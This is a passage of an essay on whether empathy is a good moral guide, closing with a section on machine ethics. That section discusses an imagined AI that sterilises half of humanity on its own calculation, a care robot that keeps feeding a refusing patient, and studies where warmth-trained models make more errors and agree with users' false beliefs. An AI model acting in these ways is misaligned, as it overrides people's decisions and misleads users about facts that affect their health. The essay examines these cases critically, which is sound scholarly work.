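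*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants. Identifying a child changed how people felt but did not increase what they said they would give. In one study, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer produced smaller donations than a description of the hospital's work.

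These results weaken Bloom's case, because the bias towards a single identified victim was one of his main examples. If a photograph makes donors feel more without making them give more, empathy distorts their giving less than Bloom feared, but it also motivates giving less than its defenders hope. Moche and colleagues also found that people who rated their feelings before deciding on a donation offered more than people who rated them afterwards, which is more favourable to emotion.

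The claim that people neglect numbers has held up better. In the close replication, participants offered about $3 on average whether the $500,000 would save one child or eight, although each dollar would do eight times as much good in the second case. The $5 limit may have hidden a difference, since many people offered the full amount. But their ratings of empathic concern, to which the limit did not apply, were also about the same for one child and for eight.

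How much people neglect numbers depends partly on how they are asked. Moche and colleagues asked people to imagine that a kindergarten wanted money for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. In the first study, people asked only about all 20 children offered $47 on average, while those who first had to say what they would give for one child offered $90 for all 20. Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found that appeals for larger groups raised more money on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where donors see several appeals side by side. Culture may also matter. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, report that people with collectivist values were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to a group.

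People's responses are not proportional to the number of people affected, but a simple comparison can make them more so. This partly supports Bloom, because comparing is a kind of reasoning. But it also suggests that people can correct for neglecting numbers without suppressing what they feel for one child.

### Nearness, similarity and fair partiality

The evidence that people favour those who are like them is stronger. Earlier experiments found large gaps in concern between political allies and opponents, and the replication with sick children found a similar but smaller gap. American participants felt less concern for identified children with Russian names and nationality than for American children, and offered them about a quarter of a standard deviation less. Psychological distance from the victim has a less consistent effect. In three donation studies, greater distance reduced willingness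 to help unidentified victims but not identified ones, so a name or a face may sometimes counteract the bias towards people who are near.

Experiments cannot settle whether such biases are faults, because that is a moral question. Slote thinks partiality is often right, and his critics partly agree. Prinz says being a partial friend may be praiseworthy, and Bloom thinks complete impartiality is neither plausible nor admirable. A father does nothing wrong by comforting his own son before another injured child, but he would be wrong to move his son up the waiting list at a hospital he manages.

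The father may feel exactly the same in both cases, so he can't use his empathy to decide when he may favour his son. He needs some understanding of his role and of what he owes to other people's children. This narrows the case against empathy, which is much more convincing when applied to judges, officials, doctors dividing scarce treatment and donors choosing between strangers than when applied to families and friends.

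### Whether concern does better

Prinz thinks concern avoids many of empathy's limits because being concerned for someone does not require sharing their feelings. Someone who shares the feelings of a drug addict taking another dose might feel elated, whereas someone concerned for her will worry. People can also be concerned about a large group or the environment. Bloom similarly says that it would be odd to claim empathy for millions of malaria victims but normal to feel concern for them.

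This shows that concern can extend further than affective sharing, but not that it does so fairly. Persson and Savulescu reply that people feel more concern for those they know, for those who have been friendly and for single individuals. The experiments mostly support them, at least on similarity. Participants reported less concern, the feeling that critics of empathy recommend, when they read about political opponents or Russian children.

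Bloom's alternative therefore depends on reasoning, which has limits too. When Small and colleagues taught people about the inconsistency between giving to identified and to statistical victims, people gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical victims. This result deserves caution because it comes from the same paper as the effect that Maier and colleagues failed to replicate, but Moche and colleagues cite a later experiment of their own with a similar outcome. Facts about effectiveness may not help much either. In a meta-analysis of research on charitable giving, people who thought a donation would be effective tended to give more, but experiments that varied its effectiveness changed giving very little (r = 0.03).

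Bloom could fairly answer that he is telling conscientious people how to choose, not predicting what the average donor will do. But a story in his own book complicates this answer. As a graduate student, he accepted the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should give to the poor, and repeated it to others until a student asked how much he gave, which was nothing. He then wrote to an aid agency, expecting charts and statistics, and received a photograph of an Indonesian boy. He was still sending money to the boy's family many years later. The photograph led him to give when Singer's argument had not, though he isn't sure whether it made him feel empathy.

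### Whether concern depends on empathy

Persson and Savulescu's deeper objection is that people would not feel concern if they had never empathised. Bloom accepts that understanding someone's feelings does not by itself produce concern, so something else must. Persson and Savulescu think it is vividly imagining what the other person feels. Being in pain makes people want it to stop, and imagining someone else's pain gives them a weaker desire for that person's pain to stop. They add that this would explain why concern and empathy have the same biases.

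The biases that concern and empathy share are weak evidence that empathy produces concern. Both could be stronger for familiar people because observers pay more attention to them. A person can also act out of concern without having time to imagine anything, for example by pulling a stranger out of the path of a bus. Persson and Savulescu explain such actions as a habit that grew out of earlier empathy. That is possible, but it makes their claim hard to test, because any concern without empathy could be attributed to past empathy.

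Bloom cites a training study as evidence that empathy and compassion can occur separately. Participants watched videos of people suffering, first after training in empathy and then after training in compassion. The empathy training increased unpleasant feelings, while the compassion training increased pleasant ones and engaged a different set of brain regions. This suggests that people can care about someone without sharing their distress, which matters for doctors and nurses who might otherwise burn out. But every participant did the empathy training first, so the study cannot show that compassion would have developed without it. The researchers also gave participants no opportunity to help anyone.

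Studying people born unable to feel pain would be a better test. Persson and Savulescu say such people cannot empathise with someone in pain, because they have no similar experience. If they still care as much as others do when someone is hurt, then people can be concerned about someone's pain without imagining how it feels.

Prinz would also rely on anger at types of action, which he thinks depends less on who the victim is. Persson and Savulescu object that parents can teach children to be outraged by almost anything, including working on Sundays. Explaining why torture deserves outrage and Sunday work does not requires mentioning the people torture harms. Anger also offers no guidance when nobody has done wrong, such as after an earthquake.

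### Hume's general point of view and Smith's spectator

Biased empathy might still be useful to people who know about the bias, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is useful to someone who knows about the error. Hume and Smith both thought people could correct for bias in their empathy.

Hume's general point of view, from which people judge someone's character by its effects on those around that person, is one such correction. He compares it to judging the size of a distant tower, which still looks small to someone who knows its height. Prinz calls the proposal bad psychology because people rarely take up this point of view, and empathy is the main thing that stops them. He is right that it is difficult, but Hume asks people to correct their judgements even when their feelings do not follow. However, a corrected judgement may not change what people do, since Batson's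 participants who favoured one person already knew that this was unfair.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith tied this kind of correction more closely to motivation. He suggested that people examine their conduct through the eyes of an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who knows the facts and has nothing to gain or lose. His best-known example concerns a humane man in Europe who hears that an earthquake has destroyed China. The man is sorry for a while and then sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith says that reason and conscience hold him back, because benevolence is too weak to overcome such strong self-love.

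Smith sounds like Bloom here, except that Smith's spectator still has feelings and considers the feelings of everyone involved. A spectator would feel for Sheri Summers but would also share the resentment of a sicker child's parents when they learned why their daughter had to wait. The spectator would recognize from that resentment that moving Sheri up the list would be unjust, so a participant who wanted the spectator's approval would have a motive not to move her.

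In *Against Bloom*, Masterson (2020) draws on Smith to argue that people need empathy to develop a conscience, so suppressing empathy would damage the conscience that is supposed to correct it. He notes that Bloom traces his notion of emotional empathy to Smith but separates feeling from understanding, which Smith did not. A weakness of Smith's method is that people have to imagine the impartial spectator for themselves. Someone who grew up among people who despised foreigners might imagine a spectator who despised them too, and find the spectator's approval reassuring.

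### Directing empathy deliberately

Persson and Savulescu's own proposal, reflective empathy, resembles these older methods. They define empathy as imagining what someone else feels, which people do spontaneously but can also do on purpose. For example, an observer notices that she feels little for a man because he is dirty or disfigured. She asks herself whether this makes his pain matter less, and concludes that it doesn't. So she tries to imagine his pain vividly, and her concern for him grows, though it may never equal her concern for a friend.

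They give a similar example involving only one person. A smoker feels little about the lung cancer he may have in 30 years, but he knows the pain would be as bad then as now. Imagining it in detail might help him quit smoking. Although his imagination is biased towards the present, nobody would advise him to stop imagining his future.

For large groups, Persson and Savulescu suggest imagining the suffering of one arbitrary member and then reminding oneself that everyone else's is just as real. Moche and colleagues' question about Christmas presents is similar, since donors thought first about one child and then about 20. Their offers rose, which is some evidence that the method could work, but the donations were hypothetical and nobody asked the donors to imagine what the child felt.

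Bloom would probably say that the observer relies on reason for everything important here, both choosing whom to imagine and doing the multiplication. Persson and Savulescu accept that fair policies may be best devised without empathy, but they doubt that people would be motivated enough to carry them out. Bloom comes close to their view when, as they note, he considers how he would design a child. He says he would be wary of removing empathy and would make sure that reason could direct and override it.

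The remaining disagreement is partly about what "empathy" means. Persson and Savulescu think that empathising with a man who has hit his thumb means imagining his pain, not feeling it. Bloom objects to feeling what others feel, but not to understanding them. Vivid imagining falls between the two. A more serious problem is that reflective empathy takes effort, which people will make only if they already care a little. Persson and Savulescu reply that slight spontaneous concern can be enough to start the process. But people often avoid empathy when they expect it to demand something of them, so reflective empathy may fail in the cases where it is most needed.

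### Empathy as a virtue

Other philosophers argue that empathy is a virtue, like courage, which people acquire through years of practice. On this view, just as a brave person has learned which dangers are worth facing, an empathic person has learned when to feel for someone, how much, and when to stop and think. Those who argue against empathy seem to assume that its faults are permanent. Prinz says that empathy is "designed for local travel", and Bloom says that expecting people to feel as much for an enemy as for their own child is like expecting them to be as hungry for dog mess as for an apple.

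There is good evidence that the amount of empathy people feel can change. Medical students tend to become less empathic during their training, and patients rate doctors as more empathic after the doctors have taken a course in empathy. But the argument against empathy is mostly that people feel more of it for some than for others. A doctor could come to feel more for every patient and still feel most for those who resemble her. The experiment in which help from one outgroup member increased the brain's response to another outgroup member's pain is more relevant, because the help reduced this bias.

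Bloom's comparison also sets the standard too high. Hardly anyone who defends empathy thinks people should feel as much for enemies as for their own children. It would be enough for people to learn to feel something for an enemy and to notice when favouring their own side becomes unfair. Still, even if well-trained empathy is a virtue, that does not make empathy a good guide for people without the training. Until its staff have that training, a hospital would do better to have a rule about its waiting list than to rely on their virtue.

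### Selective motives

A different reply is that the bias lies in people's motives, which empathy merely reflects. When people feel less for eight victims than for one, they may be holding back their feelings because they expect helping eight to be expensive or overwhelming. In one experiment, only people who were skilled at regulating their emotions felt more sympathy for one victim than for eight. If people were simply unable to respond emotionally to groups, this skill should have made no difference.

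The same reasoning applies to conflicts between groups. A soldier who feels nothing for the civilians on the other side may have learned to shut off his empathy, in which case the problem is too little of it. Bloom answers that empathy often makes the conflict worse, because people who feel for victims on their own side become angry with those who hurt them. Persson and Savulescu reply that this anger comes from a tendency to repay harm with harm. Empathy for the victim only amplifies that tendency, they argue, and empathy for the attacker can restrain it.

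Motives cannot explain every bias in empathy. Participants in the replication felt less concern for Russian children than for American ones although both appeals asked for the same amount of money, so the expected cost of helping seems unlikely to explain the gap. Bloom could also say that the cause of a bias makes no difference to the people it harms, but the cause does affect the remedy. If people suppress empathy because helping looks too costly, reducing the cost should restore some of their empathy, whereas advising them to rely less on empathy would not change the cost.

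### Whether wrongdoers deserve less empathy

The examples of bias so far involve people who did nothing wrong. Observers also respond less to the pain of cheats and killers, which could be a similar error or a fitting response to what those people deserve. Persson and Savulescu think it is fitting in at least some cases. They attribute the weaker response to cheats to a sense of justice, which they consider one of the warranted grounds for excluding people from empathy.

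Smith offers a theory of why it might be warranted. He uses "merit" to mean deserving reward and "demerit" to mean deserving punishment. An onlooker judges demerit in two steps. He first considers the wrongdoer's motives and finds that he cannot sympathise with them. He then imagines himself in the victim's position and shares the victim's resentment. Punishment is appropriate if an impartial spectator would share that resentment too. Smith does not conclude that wrongdoers should receive no sympathy. He says that people feel some compassion for a murderer on the scaffold, though they cannot share any resentment the murderer may feel towards the judge.

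Many utilitarians hold the opposing view that a given amount of pain is equally bad whoever feels it. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, considered all punishment bad in itself and justified only when it prevented something worse. Someone with this view can support prison for killers but has to regard a killer's pain as bad. On this view, an observer who minds that pain less than the same pain in someone else is mistakenly treating it as less bad than it is.

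### A drunk driver in hospital

A man drives through a red light while drunk, hits a cyclist and crashes into a wall. Both arrive at a small hospital with one nurse on duty. The driver has a broken thigh and rates his pain 8 out of 10. The cyclist has a broken wrist and rates hers 6. The nurse can give one of them a strong painkiller now, but the other must wait 20 minutes for the same drug. Assume that the ratings are comparable, the drug works at once and neither patient is in danger.

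If the nurse treats the driver first, the cyclist endures 20 minutes of pain at level 6, or 120 units. If she treats the cyclist first, the driver endures 20 minutes at level 8, or 160 units. If everyone's pain matters equally, she should treat the driver first. If she makes him wait because she feels less empathy for a drunk driver, the two patients endure 40 more units of pain in total.

Someone who believes in moral desert could say that the driver's pain counts for less. If it counted for half, his wait would amount to 80 units, and the nurse should start with the cyclist. The order changes once his pain counts for less than 6/8, or 75 percent, of hers. But it is hard to say where such a figure would come from, or how drunk he would have to be for his pain to count for a quarter less.

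Smith's theory also gives less support to this discount than it might seem to. The nurse cannot sympathise with the driver's recklessness and shares the cyclist's anger, so on his account the driver deserves punishment. But Smith says that a resentful person wants the offender to suffer *because of* the wrong he did, and a delay in receiving morphine would do this only if someone withheld the drug as a penalty. Deciding on penalties is a court's job. The nurse might therefore fittingly feel less sorry for the driver, but still have no right to keep him waiting.

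The two views differ more clearly when both patients rate their pain 7. Equal concern then gives the nurse no reason to prefer either, so she could toss a coin. Many people would think she should start with the cyclist, who is only there because of the driver, and a belief in desert explains why. But if the driver is the only patient, almost nobody would want her to leave him in pain for 20 minutes because he deserves it. The most plausible version of the desert view therefore lets the nurse treat the driver second when the pain is equal, but still holds that he is entitled to relief.

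Even this version would not justify much of the reduced empathy in the experiments. The unfair players in the trust game had kept a few points, and a painful shock is a harsh punishment for that. Participants who felt less for a political opponent with a sprained ankle knew which party the person supported, but very little about what the person had done. Desert could affect how much a person's pain matters, but not how intense it is, so people who underestimate the pain of someone they dislike are mistaken on either view.

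The nurse also has a practical reason to keep some empathy for the driver. He may smell of alcohol because a bottle broke in the crash, and he may have run the red light because he had his first epileptic seizure. If she feels only for the cyclist, she is less likely to ask the question that would show the driver did nothing wrong.

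## Empathy in machine ethics

The nurse might ask a language model which patient should get the painkiller first. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of human writing to produce text. Many of the people who wrote that text held a grudge against drunk drivers, and many cared more about their own group than about others. The model's advice could repeat their biases even though it has no grudge of its own. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, also ask whether a machine needs something like empathy to treat people well.

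### Predicting the feelings of insiders and outsiders

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, tested whether models reproduce the human gap in empathy between groups. They told a model to take on an identity, such as "a white person", and gave it a short account of something that had happened to someone else, such as a run of job rejections, along with that person's group. The model predicted how strongly that person had felt a particular emotion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Every account appeared with every combination of identities, so differences between the accounts could not produce a gap.

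The 6,050 accounts came from real people and covered 12 emotions, including sadness, shame and joy. The identities covered four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions. For each pair of identities, the researchers averaged the predictions over all accounts. They then calculated how much higher the average was for pairs from the same group, in standard deviations across all pairs. The first three columns of figures below come from the basic prompt, and the last is an average over seven versions of the prompt.

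| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

For race in Llama-3.1-8B, the gap with the basic prompt was 1.73 standard deviations of 15.37 points each, or about 27 points out of 100. The same calculation gives about 13 points when the researchers rewrote the accounts in the third person, and about 52 when they used one of the prompts that insisted more strongly on staying in character.

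That increase suggests that much of the gap comes from role-play. If many white people underestimate what Black people feel, a model that accurately imitates a white person will underestimate it too. Among nationalities, Llama-3.1-8B predicted the weakest emotions when it played a Palestinian judging an Israeli, which Hou and colleagues attribute to the history of conflict. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what models have learned about relations between groups than of how they treat people without an assigned identity. The gap almost disappeared in the largest model, but four models are too few to show that size was the reason.

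The models also estimated someone else's feelings, which is closer to judging how much pain a person is in than to caring about it. Hou and colleagues do not think language models can empathise.

### Advice about patients in pain

Medical advice is a more practical test, because a biased recommendation could leave someone in pain. Early results conflicted. BIDMC, a Boston hospital, reported in *All Too Human* (2024) that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, like human trainees, underrated Black patients' pain compared with white patients'. Yet Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI model shows no racial or sex differences in opioid recommendations* describes a study of GPT-4 and Gemini that found no such differences.

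A much larger test supports the second result. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models written cases of patients in pain. They wrote six with a model's help and took another 50, which they gave to most of the models, from an existing set written by a clinician. They changed only the patient's race and sex, stating them or implying them with a name, and compared each version with the same case about a White man.

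Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 69 that chance alone could produce. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the clinician's cases, no identity changed the average pain rating by more than 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model's results, and all of them favoured Black patients.

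The results for opioids are less certain, because the data could not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often models offered them. Still, the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model recommended the higher dose for the White man in 6 percent of its responses, and another did so in 93 percent.

In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Repeating the number does not mean that a model believed the patient. The researchers removed the ratings because a copied number cannot reveal a bias. Their other cases were short and required answers in a fixed format, so longer conversations could produce different results. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google included cheaper ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than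 the strongest available in 2026.

Income and employment may matter more than race. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, each with 34 versions of the patient's identity. The models gave patients with low incomes or no job higher risk scores but recommended opioids for them less often, even when the clinical details were identical. Young and Matthews also cite a study of emergency triage in which a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in patients' priority, while race did not. People often hold such things against a patient, as participants in *The blame game* did with drug users, so a model without a racial bias could still repeat other human biases.

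*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also found that Chinese models agreed slightly more with men than with women about pain treatment (4.25 versus 4.12 in one case and 3.24 versus 3.07 in another). Newer models are not always less biased. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that patients' identities affected GPT-5's emergency decisions at least as much as GPT-4o's, although the study did not look at pain specifically.

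An experiment closer to the human research on perceived merit would keep the injury the same and change only what the patient had done. In the nurse's case, the driver could have been drunk in one version and had a seizure in the other.

### A robot that swaps places with a cat

A machine could estimate how its actions affect others instead of copying human responses from text. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) proposed an early method based on the golden rule of treating others as you would like to be treated.

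The method extends reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep Q-learning, a neural network learns a function Q, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. A robot that maximises only its own reward may harm others simply because nothing in the reward mentions them. The empathic version therefore adds an estimate of how well the other agent is doing. In the example of a robot that shares a room with a cat, it works as follows:

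1. The robot acts, receives a reward and observes the new situation.
2. It uses the result to improve Q, its estimate of its own future reward.
3. It constructs an imaginary situation in which it and the cat have swapped places.
4. It uses Q to estimate how much reward it could get from the cat's position, and treats this as the cat's prospects.
5. It combines the two values and uses the result to train a second function, Q_emp, which determines its later actions.

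The combined value is:

β × (reward + γ × best Q in its own place) + (1 − β) × γ × best Q in the cat's place.

"Best Q" is the value of the best action available in that position. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The programmer also chooses β, which sets how selfish the robot is. At β = 1 the robot ignores the cat, and at β = 0 it considers only the cat's estimated prospects.

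Suppose the robot can either move into a position from which it will probably hit the cat or stay away. Each move brings a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The robot's own prospects are better if it hits the cat, because the cat can also damage the robot.

| Move | Best Q, own place | Best Q, cat's place | Value at β = 1 | Value at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cat | 10 | 2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
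| Keep clear | 8 | 8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

For example, the first move at β = 0.5 has a value of 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 5.9. The selfish robot moves towards the cat, while the robot that gives both equal weight stays away from it. With these invented numbers, the choice changes at β = 0.75.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two simple grid simulations. In the first, the robot earned a reward for every step it survived, and a collision could harm either the robot or the cat. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived less well, because a harmed cat left the room, which removed the only danger. In the second, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less to its collector than the one before. The rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

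### When the other has different needs

The robot judges the cat's position by what would be good for a robot. If the robot needs electricity, it will rate a place beside a wall socket as excellent for the cat, even though the cat has no use for a socket. The algorithm can only put itself in the other's place, whereas a person can instead concentrate on what the other feels.

This could cause serious mistakes in care. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) includes a case by Fabio Fossa in which a seriously ill woman of sound mind decides to stop eating, but her robot carer keeps feeding her. A robot that imagined itself in her place might treat her refusal to eat as it would its own flat battery, and also keep feeding her.

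The simulations could not reveal this problem because the researchers assumed the human valued batteries exactly as the robot did. They also supplied the code for swapping places, which worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest either applying the method only to harms, which different agents are more likely to share, or using others' behaviour and complaints to learn what they want.

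The usual way of training language models has since come closer to the second suggestion. Developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, so they do not have to assume that people want what a machine would want. In 2019, Bussmann and colleagues thought learning from human preferences was promising but expensive. Another drawback is that people may prefer a pleasing answer to a true one.

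Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues proposed in 2023 that robots should have a stake in avoiding harm to themselves. The robot in the cat simulation already had a simple version of this, since a collision could end its rewards, and it could use its own experience of danger to estimate danger to the cat. But the same vulnerability gave the selfish robot a reason to get rid of the cat. The robot that protected the cat did so only because the programmers gave the cat's prospects some weight. Being vulnerable may help a machine recognise harm to others, but it does not by itself make the machine avoid causing that harm.

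### Whether good behaviour is enough

Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, argue that moral decisions require empathy and that "all machines by default are psychopaths." They imagine an artificial intelligence that calculates a 60 percent chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing, and so releases a virus that sterilises half of humanity. They think most people would imagine how this affected themselves and their families, and would find it abhorrent for that reason.

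The example shows that a machine with the wrong priorities could be dangerous, but not that a machine needs to share people's feelings. A rule against sterilising people without their consent would also forbid releasing the virus. And a machine that did share people's feelings might release the virus anyway, out of distress at the prospect of everyone's death. Gonier and colleagues say that the machine must at least understand how its actions affect people's emotions. But psychopaths often understand this well, so this understanding would not prevent the danger that Gonier and colleagues worry about.

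In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), language models did well on tests of understanding other people's feelings but scored far below humans on a questionnaire about sharing them. These results seem to fit the comparison with psychopaths, but the questionnaire is poor evidence because it relies on self-description, and how a model describes itself may depend largely on how its developers trained it.

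Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of the machine ethicists who contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, require only that a machine behave ethically. They argue that emotions often lead people to act wrongly, which is close to Bloom's case against empathy. In their view, a robot should recognise people's feelings and respond to them properly but have none of its own. It should act on an ethical principle that it learns from cases where ethicists agree and that people can inspect. The principle has to cover more than safety, because a robot looking after a small boy might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car.

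Whether this is enough depends on how well the principle works in situations nobody foresaw. The Andersons report some success with this in their own projects. But a principle learned from cases that ethicists agree on gives the least guidance where they disagree, as they do about whether the drunk driver's pain counts for less. The Andersons accept this limit and recommend leaving such decisions to people.

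The comparison with psychopaths is also partly misleading, because a psychopath has selfish motives and may hurt people to get what he wants. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, points out that nobody has to program a machine to break moral rules out of self-interest. But a machine can cause harm without selfish motives. A robot whose only goal is a clean floor might injure a cat while vacuuming. To prevent this, the robot has to give some weight to the cat's welfare, as the golden-rule robot does. Doing so serves part of the function of empathic concern, whether or not the robot feels anything.

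The contributors disagree about whether a machine should imitate feelings. The Andersons think it is wrong to make vulnerable people believe that a robot has feelings for them. Rosas replies that a robot may need to imitate emotion to make a patient feel cared for, and that this is not deceptive if the robot really follows ethical principles.

### Warm language and wrong answers

Imitating warmth can affect more than a language model's tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o. They took real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer, with more empathy and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained each of the five models further on the rewritten replies. The training set contained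 3,667 pairs of messages, according to Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The researchers gave the original and warm models factual questions with checkable answers. The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points for medical knowledge, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer no, while a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

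When users expressed sadness in a question, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 7.4 points higher without the sadness. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, which researchers call sycophancy.

After warmth training, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. The training therefore did not simply make them less capable. Further training in itself did not cause the extra errors either. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This comparison is good evidence but does not completely isolate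 the effect of warmth, because the cold replies were also more direct, and directness may make a model more likely to correct people.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the connection between warmth and errors from human writing, in which people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other. If so, developers might be able to weaken it by training models on replies that are kind but still correct the user's mistakes, though the experiment did not test this. In the preprint, simply instructing two of the models to be warm also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

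These results concern the language of empathy, not empathic concern. If a sad man with chest pains believes that coughing will help, someone who wanted things to go better for him would tell him it won't. A model that agrees with him may make him feel better for a moment, but he could die if he coughs instead of calling an ambulance.
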